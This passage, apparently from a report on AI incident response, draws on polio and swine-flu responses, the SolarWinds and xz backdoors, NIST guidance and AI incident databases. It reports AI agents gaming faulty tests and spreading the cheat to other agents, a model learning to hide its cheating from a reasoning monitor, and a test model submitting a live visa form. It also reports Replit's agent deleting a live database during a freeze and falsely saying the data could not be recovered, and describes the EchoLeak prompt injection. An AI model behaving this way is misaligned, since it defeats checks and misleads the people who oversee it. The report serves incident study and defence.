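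The Annex 2 list covers only wild-type polio, so this vaccine-derived strain was not on it. The case still qualified for notification under the four questions, since polio in New York was plainly both serious and unexpected, and the United States notified WHO. Officials never found a second paralysed patient. It is hard to say whether the vaccinations prevented one, because with a ratio of one in 1,900 there might not have been another even without them.

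### Setting a pace for the response

New York's doctors reported the weakness within about a week of the first symptoms, but nobody knew it was polio for about four weeks. Whether that was fast depends on which interval is measured. Frieden and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard measure called 7-1-7. A health system should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one more day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. These actions include starting an investigation, getting laboratory confirmation, and beginning suitable treatment and infection control.

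Bochner and colleagues (2023) carried out the first evaluation across several countries. They applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

| Part of the target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

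More events met all three parts than the 19% or so expected if the parts were independent, so an event that went well at one stage was somewhat more likely to go well at the others. Detection delays arose most often in clinics and hospitals, where staff did not recognise what they were seeing.

Because 7-1-7 times each part separately, a slow start is harder to hide. A developer that timed only the last step of the visa case, from discovery to notification, would look prompt, but 7-1-7 also includes the months before discovery.

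### The pandemic that never came

Acting on a handful of cases can go wrong, and the standard example is the US response to swine influenza in 1976. That January, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them, Private David Lewis, left his sickbed to join a march and died on 4 February. Most of the sick soldiers had that winter's ordinary strain, but Lewis and several others had a swine influenza virus that resembled the cause of the 1918 pandemic. Gaydos and colleagues (2006) later reported that the swine virus infected up to 230 soldiers and made 13 severely ill, including Lewis. They found no trace of it at the base after 9 February, or anywhere outside the base, so the outbreak was probably over before the government began to discuss it.

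In the spring of 1976, nobody could be sure whether swine influenza would spread widely. In March David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" it would, but he gave no probability. He recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

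Vaccination against swine influenza began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. In November doctors started to report vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and no pandemic followed. Schonberger and colleagues (1979) counted 532 patients who had developed the syndrome after a recent vaccination, and estimated slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total.

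Today the Fort Dix influenza would rightly fall under the always-notify list, as a new subtype. But notifying WHO commits a government to very little. The trouble came from the next step, when officials decided at once both to make a vaccine and to give it. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who reviewed the affair for the incoming health secretary, criticised them for deciding more than they had to and for setting no point at which to reconsider.

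The government could have decided separately whether to buy the vaccine and whether to use it. Manufacturers needed months, so the government had to order the vaccine in the spring or go without. But it could have stored the doses and set a trigger for using them, such as one confirmed case of person-to-person spread outside Fort Dix. At least one of the CDC's advisers raised the idea of a stockpile at the time. The government would still have spent much of the money, but unless the trigger was met, nobody would have been vaccinated and the vaccine would have caused no cases of Guillain-Barré.

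Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the original choice, arguing that influenza can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. The campaign supports their point, since it took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population. This was a strong argument in March for being ready to vaccinate early, but a much weaker one by October, after eight months without a single case traced to the Fort Dix outbreak. Officials would have had to notice the lack of cases if a review had been scheduled for September. AI developers face a similar choice between steps that are easy to undo, such as pausing a test, and steps that are not, such as retraining a model based on a guess about the cause.

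### Contagion and shared faults

Infection spreads from one host to the next, so a first case means that people who are still healthy are at risk. Copies of an AI model share their faults from the start, so isolating the one that filed the visa application would have protected nobody. The developer has to search for other runs in which the same circumstances arose, with a practice copy failing to load, rather than trace the first case's contacts. The developer can also repair every copy at once, which a health ministry cannot do with patients.

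However, some AI failures pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

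When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of each other's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments that changed only the record's contents, because neighbours also have other things in common. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so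 the spread depended heavily on the task.

In the same experiments, agents also cheated because of a fault in their shared instructions. In the first round, when the record was empty and there was no earlier cheating to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when they did not. A responder who finds several cheating agents therefore has to check both their shared instructions and what they have seen of each other's work.

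Where the failure did spread, speed and isolation mattered much as they do in an outbreak. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so starting again with a clean context works a little like quarantine.

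The results may not apply far beyond this setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

The always-notify list is harder to apply to AI than the rest of Annex 2. Smallpox and polio are on the list after centuries of experience with them, and each has a name, a laboratory test and a well-understood course. Very few AI failures have any of these, although some developers have begun to write short lists of events that staff must always escalate. For now, most AI anomalies resemble the events of unknown cause in step 3, which officials have to judge by the four questions. The national offices in Haustein's study had the most trouble with those questions when the event was borderline.

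## How does cybersecurity turn one intrusion into a standard response?

Computer security teams usually first notice something minor, such as a slow machine or a login at an odd hour, and have to decide what to do before they know the cause. Similar oddities exposed much larger problems in 1988, 2020 and 2024. The 1988 and 2020 incidents also led to lasting procedures, while the 2024 incident led mostly to warnings.

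### The Morris worm and the first response team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, administrators at several American universities noticed their computers becoming extremely slow. The cause was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released it that day. The worm checked whether each new machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes", so he programmed it to ignore that answer one time in seven. He badly underestimated how fast the copies would accumulate. The worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to a common but rough estimate.

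Staff at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the worm and worked out how it functioned, and Berkeley posted its first fixes early the next morning. Getting the fixes to everyone else was harder. Some sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut off the email carrying the fixes. A friend of Morris's anonymously sent instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until they were of little use.

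Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team, later renamed the CERT Coordination Center, ran a 24-hour telephone line, collected reports and warned sites about flaws. Other organisations copied the model. In 1991 NIST published a guide to building such teams, which Nelson lists as the earliest predecessor of its current incident guidance. The repairs for the worm fixed particular programs and soon stopped mattering, but a contact point was useful for any later incident.

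### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye was an American security company whose staff logged in from home with a password and a code from their phones. In late 2020, its security team noticed that one employee had two phones registered. Kevin Mandia, then the chief executive, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2021 that a colleague called the employee, who had not registered the second phone. An intruder had stolen the employee's password and registered their own phone.

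FireEye's investigators found that the intruder had stolen tools the company used to test its clients' defences, and FireEye announced the theft on 8 December. The investigators then traced the intrusion back to the earliest sign of entry, a server running SolarWinds' network management product, Orion. They found no other explanation for how the intruder had got in, so they took the software apart and discovered a backdoor in an official update. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed that update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the attackers had gone further than the initial backdoor.

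FireEye published its findings on 13 December, along with detection rules that anyone could use. The same day, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion by noon on 14 December.

The US Justice Department had already seen part of the same attack in May 2020, when it noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion, according to Kim Zetter's 2023 account in *Wired*. Its investigators suspected the software and contacted SolarWinds, but the company's engineers found no flaw, and the department later bought the product. The department's anomaly was arguably closer to the real cause than FireEye's. But FireEye could establish with one phone call that the second phone was hostile, while nobody had an equally quick way to find out what the unusual traffic meant.

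The attack also showed that federal agencies handled intrusions in different ways, which made it hard to compare their findings. Executive Order 14028, signed in May 2021, told CISA to write "a standard set of operational procedures (playbook)" for agencies. CISA first published its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* that November, with one playbook for incidents and another for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. The incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity if an agency has declared a major incident or has not yet reasonably ruled one out, so agencies have to follow the procedure early, while they are still unsure whether the incident is major.

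CISA later had an incident that its own playbooks did not cover. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a CISA contractor left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public folder on the code-sharing site GitHub for almost six months. GitGuardian, a security firm, found the folder and on 15 May 2026 asked for help in reaching the agency. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, CISA was not set up to receive reports about its own weaknesses, which delayed its response. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* adds that the agency had no playbook for GitHub and cloud services and spent the early part of the incident writing one. An AI developer could easily be just as unprepared to receive outside reports, since a website owner may be the first to notice a stray agent and may not know whom to tell.

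### Half a second in xz

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed and needed a computer with little else running. He noticed that SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely, was using a surprising amount of processing power. Logins that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8.

Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It pointed to a library from xz, a widely used compression package. He then remembered an odd error message from automated tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He examined the package and found that somebody had hidden a backdoor in the two latest releases. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer.

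Freund told the security team of Debian, a version of Linux, on 28 March. He published his findings the next day, with a colleague's script to check machines for the tampered library. Linux distributors withdrew the releases, which had mostly reached test versions of Linux and versions that get new software early. The incident did not lead to a standing procedure on the scale of CERT or the federal playbooks, but in April two open-source foundations published a list of warning signs, such as unfamiliar contributors pressing a maintainer to hand over control.

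People retell these stories because the anomalies turned out to matter. Nobody counts the slow logins that have ordinary causes, so a manager can't use the stories to estimate what share of small anomalies deserve a day's work. The stories do show that recognizing an anomaly requires knowing what is normal. FireEye had a record of which phones belonged to whom, and Freund knew roughly how long a login should take.

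### From a finding to a rule

After an event like the second phone, a security team usually works through six steps. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers most of them in some form.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The team copies the login and registration records before anyone deletes the phone or resets the account. It also logs its own actions, so that nobody later mistakes a responder's login for the intruder's.
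2. **Reconstruct the sequence.** Investigators put the events in order and note which machines and accounts each one involved. At FireEye, this led from the phone back to the Orion server.
3. **Write a detection rule.** A simple version is "raise an alert when an account that already has a phone registers another".
4. **Search old records with it.** This is the look-back search. It may find earlier victims, and it also shows how often the rule would have raised a false alarm.
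5. **Add it to the playbook.** The alert needs an owner, a time limit and a next step, for example "ring the employee within an hour, and suspend the account if nobody answers".
6. **Rehearse.** An exercise can reveal, for instance, that the security team has no current telephone numbers for staff.

Nelson and colleagues insist most strongly that responders search beyond the first machine. If responders skip that search or do it superficially, they may underestimate the incident, and it could continue unnoticed and "indefinitely on other targets". The search is only possible if old records still exist. The tampered Orion updates dated from the spring of 2020, so an organisation that kept only 90 days of network logs could not have seen the start of its intrusion when the news broke in December.

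The look-back search also helps a team decide whether a rule is worth keeping. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who replace their phones every three years. The rule would raise about 1,000 alerts a year, or four per working day. At five minutes a call, checking them would take 20 minutes a day. A large company could justify that time even if the rule caught one intruder in a decade. A rule that produced 400 alerts a day would need to be narrower, or a computer would have to do the first check.

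### Why some rules expire quickly

Security analyst David Bianco proposed the Pyramid of Pain in 2013 to explain why some detection rules are more useful than others. He ranked the clues a defender can look for by how much trouble blocking each one causes attackers. The levels below run from bottom to top, with examples from the SolarWinds attack.

| What the rule looks for | Example | How hard it is for the attacker to change |
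|---|---|---|
| File hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents | The tampered Orion file | Trivial |
| IP address | A server that controlled the backdoor | Easy |
| Domain name | The web domain the backdoor contacted | Simple |
| Traces on a network or machine | Traffic disguised as Orion's own reports | Annoying |
| Tools | A custom program for loading further malware | Challenging |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Entering through a supplier's update, then forging login credentials | Tough |

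Changing one character in a file gives it a different hash, so a rule that looks for the old hash will miss the new file. An attacker can also rent another server within minutes, but learning a new way to break in and move through a network takes much longer. Microsoft reported in January 2021 that the SolarWinds attackers varied file names, folders and control servers from one machine to the next, so these details from one victim were often useless for finding another.

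Rules at the bottom of the pyramid are still worth writing on the first day. They are quick to share and seldom raise false alarms, because hardly any uncompromised computer has a file with the same hash as the malicious one. The domain name that FireEye published let thousands of organisations check their records that week. The script Freund published for xz was the same kind of rule. It looked for a particular sequence of bytes, so it would not find a backdoor hidden in a different package.

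Behaviour rules stay useful longer than narrower rules but flag more innocent people, since most employees who register a second phone have just bought one. A team therefore often needs both a narrow rule to find other victims of this attack and a broader rule to detect the next one.

### What NIST changed in 2025

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to post-incident review. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and narrow in scope, and that teams resolved most of them within a day or two. A separate team could respond, review the incident afterwards and use the lessons to prepare for the next one. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. If the team waits until recovery ends to share its lessons, other parts of the organisation may suffer the same attack first.

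The third revision, published by NIST in April 2025, replaces the circle with six functions that run alongside each other. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and are part of ordinary security risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from any of the six go straight into continuous improvement, so an analyst who notices a new attack method on the second day of an incident should tell the people who run the defences that same day.

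The guide also contains less practical detail than the old one, on the grounds that methods change too quickly, and differ too much between organisations, for a single document to cover them and stay current. It refers readers to other resources, including CISA's playbooks, for examples.

The guide separates events, which are any observable occurrences, from adverse events, which have a negative consequence, and incidents. Staff declare an incident by applying written criteria to its "known and assumed characteristics", so they can act on a reasonable assumption before they have proof. They should rank incidents by risk rather than simply take them in order of arrival. The guide also distinguishes escalation, which generally means adding resources or time, from elevation, which usually means involving more senior managers. Most organisations call both escalation, but the distinction is useful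 because a response may need only one of them. For example, an unexplained login may need only three more analysts, while a decision to shut down a profitable service may need only one executive.

Nelson and colleagues suggest documenting procedures for the most common types of incident, because nobody can write one for every situation. An organisation following this advice would have little reason to write a procedure for a strange event it had seen only once. However, their guide makes an exception for important processes that staff may need in an emergency, and halting an AI agent seems to qualify.

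### How severe is it?

The US government grades cyber incidents on a six-level scale. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* defines the levels, and *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, by Matthews, lists their colours from a draft update of December 2024.

| Level | Colour | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1, low | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
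| 2, medium | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3, high | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4, severe | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on most of them |
| 5, emergency | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives |

Every agency is meant to use the level to judge how urgent an incident is, how senior the people coordinating the response should be and how much to spend on it. An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and the government may form a special group to coordinate the agencies involved, as it did for SolarWinds in December 2020.

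Agencies report facts such as how far the incident has disrupted their work, what information it exposed and how hard recovery will be. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), the government's analysts then assess who the attacker is, the potential impact and whether other sectors depend on the affected system. A formula combines the answers into a weighted average, which determines the incident's level.

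The schema would have put the second phone at level 0 on the day FireEye's staff noticed it, the same level as a phone that an employee had forgotten registering. Level 0 covers both events that someone has checked and found harmless and events that nobody has checked yet. This causes few problems in a national scheme, which mostly receives reports after someone has looked into them. An AI developer that used the scale for its own triage would need to separate the two. It could give unchecked anomalies their own grade, with a deadline for moving them up or down.

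An average can also hide a single severe impact. A guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, scores AI incidents from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact and uses the highest score. An event that scores 4 for exposing data and 1 for everything else would average 1.6, but OWASP's method grades it 4. This method will sometimes overrate an event, but that seems better than underrating one during triage, when several of the scores are guesses.

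### Is this enough for AI?

At NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents involving AI were any different. They put these questions next to a diagram of the new six-function cycle.

Most of the speakers on attacks against AI thought the old approach needed changes but not replacement. In an abstract collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejects both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that responders should start again. He argues that the usual cycle still applies but cracks in four places when the system is an agent:

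- Signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look.
- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it has permission to do, since cutting off part of a network may not stop it.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for whoever oversees the system, as well as a repair.
- Investigators can't reconstruct what happened unless someone recorded the exact conditions beforehand.

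Saul, of Amazon, likewise wrote that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", though he listed unfamiliar choices, such as whether to stop an agent halfway through a job or return to an earlier version of the model. James Perry, who runs incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, was more doubtful. He wrote that traditional methods were not designed for AI systems, whose activity is often short-lived and unlogged.

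All three were speaking in a session called "AI Under Attack", so their answers assume an attacker. Brennen (2026) had looked at failures more broadly in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. Her organisation, IQT, studied 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. That sample is too old to include today's agents, and journalists may be more likely to hear about a biased algorithm than a stolen model. Even so, guidance that covers only attacks would probably leave out a large share of incidents.

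NIST also planned to address attacks on AI separately from misuse and malfunction, by updating its cybersecurity guidance for attacks and writing recommendations for the other two. Five months later, NIST and its partner agencies published their definition of a control incident.

### No attacker and nothing to patch

A control incident has no attacker, and it may have no flaw that a patch would fix. The visa model, for example, used the live form the way its owners intended people to use it.

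Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn what the intruder wants and where else they have been. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because watching delays the return to normal. A developer that finds its own agent on a live website has much less to gain by waiting, because there is no attacker to learn about. The developer can stop the run, keep the transcript and study the behaviour later by replaying the run in a closed environment.

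Bianco's ranking still holds, although his reason for it mostly doesn't apply here. An attacker gets around a narrow block by moving to another server, but a rule that blocks only the visa site fails because the model's next task leads to a different site. A rule about behaviour, such as "a model under test submits something outside its test environment", still applies. Developers can also accidentally train a model to evade a rule, as an attacker would. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about them. A team that uses its detection rule to train the model may therefore find that the rule stops working.

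The lack of a patch affects recovery more seriously. After an ordinary intrusion, a team can install a corrected program and test whether the hole is closed. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out that repairing an AI system may mean rewriting its instructions, reducing its access or training it further, and any of these can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. They recommend rerunning a standing set of tests after each repair to check for the original fault and any new ones. These tests can show that the faulty behaviour has become rarer, but not that it has gone.

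Finding the cause can also take weeks, so Brennen wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed, covering what to do with the system while the cause is still unknown. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a series of steps short of a full shutdown, such as withdrawing an agent's access to one outside service within minutes. For the visa model, the first step might have been to remove its ability to submit forms while still letting it read web pages. The developer would need to have built and tested that control in advance.

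Evidence also needs more preparation. A copy of a hard disk preserves much of what an investigator needs after a conventional break-in. To examine an agent's action, a developer also needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, the contents of the pages it read and the permissions it held at the time. Web pages change, and a supplier may replace a model that a company rents. Even with a complete record, the agent may act differently when it runs again, so Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to rely mainly on the logs.

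Security companies can also share what they find fairly easily. FireEye's detection rules helped its customers and competitors defend against a common enemy. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) argues that accidents and malfunctions are politically harder to share than security flaws, because data that would improve safety can also support a product liability claim. McGregor runs the AI Incident Database, which has tried to collect such events anyway, largely from public reports.

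## What do AI incident databases record, and can a response be built on them?

McGregor's AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its stated purpose is to help future researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. A company whose agent has just done something strange could search it for a similar event and might well find one. But the entry would seldom show how anyone noticed the event, how quickly they reacted or what they tried first, and a response protocol consists mostly of decisions about these things.

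### How the main collections work

Four public collections cover AI incidents of every kind.

| Collection | Where entries come from | Who checks them | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a published source | Human editors, who don't investigate the facts | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Automatic collection from the news | Language models | Yes, as hazards |
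| AIAAIC | Public reports and voluntary submissions | Its own editors | Often, because it also covers controversies |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models, with spot checks | Those that the AI Incident Database admits |

In the AIID, a "report" is a published source, usually a news article, and an "incident" is a short numbered summary that editors write from one or more reports. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, which is why many incident titles contain the word "reportedly". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents as 1,600.

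The rule on near harm usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped as designed. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't. A stray visa application that the developer's own network filter blocked would probably be excluded for the same reason. The guide also normally excludes errors that remain inside testing, so an anomaly that reviewers catch in the laboratory doesn't normally qualify, even if somebody wants to submit it.

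The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 18,700 incidents and hazards by the end of October 2026, according to the OECD. It works only from news coverage. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process, though the models involved may have changed since:

1. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event.
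2. Two OpenAI models in turn sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, severity and other details from three of the articles.
5. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries and merges any that match.

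The OECD does not independently verify the result. It also collects articles for only four days after an event, and warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A lawsuit filed a month after an accident could therefore become a second entry, whereas AIID editors would attach it to the first. Such duplicates probably account for a small part of the difference in size between the two databases. Automatic collection and a broad category of hazards must account for more.

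In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which governments can use to record incidents in a comparable way. The monitor already uses some of the framework's fields, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders, and the OECD has been developing a form for people to submit incidents directly. Those fields help policymakers compare harms across countries, but they wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to stop an agent.

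AIAAIC is an independent project that covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It includes controversies, so an entry need not describe a completed harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that, like the AIID, AIAAIC can hold only what somebody has published or chosen to submit.

The MIT tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, and doesn't accept reports itself. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's creators, told TIME that the AIID lumps very different technologies together, which makes trends hard to see.

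MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of the method. Two experts read the reports on ten incidents and separately rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with wide gaps counting more heavily, so the experts disagreed about 69% as much as they would have by chance. Several models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Because the experts agreed so little, this is better evidence that severity scales are hard to apply consistently than that the models rate well. Staff grading a live event will have less to read and less time, so a developer that writes its own scale could have two people separately grade the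 same practice events before relying on it.

### The Replit deletion, field by field

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

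Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project and that the agent confirmed it when he asked. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide describes a rollback feature that covers database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog.

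AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers the event in a single paragraph, with links to five press reports and fields for the date, the parties and the systems involved. It is a fair summary for a general reader. Somebody who has to handle a similar event would find most of the important facts missing:

| What a responder needs | What the entry contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Replit AI agent" and "LLM-integrated code assistant" | The underlying model, its version and its standing instructions |
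| Logs | Links to press articles | The commands the agent ran and what it had read beforehand |
| Time of detection | An incident date of 18 July 2025 | When the deletion happened, and how long it took Lemkin to notice |
| First decision | Nothing | Whether anybody withdrew the agent's access before questioning it |
| What stopped the event | Nothing | Whether something interrupted the agent or it had simply finished |
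| What failed to stop it | Repeated instructions not to make changes | Whether anything apart from those instructions protected the database |

The most useful missing fact, in the last row, is whether a technical lock enforced the freeze. If the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, any company that relies on similar instructions has the same weakness and should fix it today. If there was a lock and it failed, the lesson is mainly for Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced within days that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which suggests that instructions were the main protection. The entry is labeled "Responded", but its summary omits this remedy.

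The list of parties would also mislead a reader trying to work out who could have intervened. Lemkin and SaaStr appear only as harmed parties, although Lemkin was operating the agent and was probably the person best placed to halt it. Several products appear among the developers and deployers, contrary to the current guide for editors.

The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), contains a plainer error. It refers to "permanent data loss" and gives that loss as a reason for classing the event as an incident. A language model wrote the text, and the monitor produces its summaries when it first adds an event, before much of the follow-up has appeared. The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered quite possibly reached this official-looking record through Lemkin's early posts and the first news stories. A responder who took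 the record as a precedent would overestimate the damage and might not look for a way to restore the data.

### The data that investigators need

Ezell and colleagues drew on methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to work out how investigators could find the causes of an agent's failure. They divided these causes into three groups.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks, such as its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, more access than the task requires or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, and they occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for flaws in behaviour,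 without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

In the Replit case, the four kinds of error lead to different repairs. If the agent overlooked the freeze (an error of observation), repeating the instruction before every command might help. If it thought the freeze covered code but not data (understanding), clearer wording might be enough. If it correctly represented the freeze in its reasoning and went ahead anyway (decision-making), no wording would be reliable, and the deployer would have to withdraw the agent's access to live data. If it meant to run a harmless command and got the command wrong (action execution), the best remedy might be to make it try every command on a test copy first.

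The press articles can't settle which of these happened. They quote the agent's later admission, but an explanation that a model produces when questioned is not a record of what led to the action. Even the reasoning a model writes before acting is an imperfect guide, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. They want investigators to have three kinds of data:

- Activity logs, with the instructions the agent received, the material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each. These should also cover the other parts of the system, such as filters.
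- System documentation and access, including the exact version, a log of recent changes and the settings needed to run the agent again under the same conditions.
- Information about tools, such as what each one allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before, during and after the event.

Investigators can easily overlook the change log. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change to Grok's standing instructions. An investigator with a change log could find such a change in minutes, while someone with only the strange replies might spend days examining the training data.

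Developers would not have to publish all this. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the version, the tools and a redacted log by default, while developers keep the sensitive material for investigators who ask. Developers need to keep it long enough for a look-back search. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest longer storage for agents that can do more damage, such as those that make purchases from users' accounts.

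Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could name plausible factors of all three kinds, but they couldn't determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied. The framework therefore helped them raise good questions, but this case couldn't show how well it helps investigators answer them. The full list of data is also far too long to collect during triage. A protocol could instead require the first responder to preserve the logs and the version number, and leave the rest to investigators.

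### Deciding what counts as one event

Even with perfect logs, someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies four recurring difficulties, all of which would also affect a developer's internal log.

It is often unclear when an AI incident began or ended. In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could not tell exactly when the algorithm began to do harm, and some of the harm, such as the removal of children into foster care, has no obvious end. The AIID gives each incident one main date, which is enough for a timeline of events but not for timing each stage of a response, as public health's 7-1-7 target does.

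Many events also repeat. The AIID calls a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system as another incident, with similar causes and similar harm. During triage, though, people usually don't know the cause. Two crashes of the same model of car can look identical in a database even if one began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign, and fixing one problem would not fix the other. A developer with twenty visa filings could log each one separately and link them, so that investigators can later count them as one incident or twenty.

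Some harm is visible only across a whole population. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify any one viewer who was harmed. An escalation rule that requires an identifiable victim would never apply to such a case.

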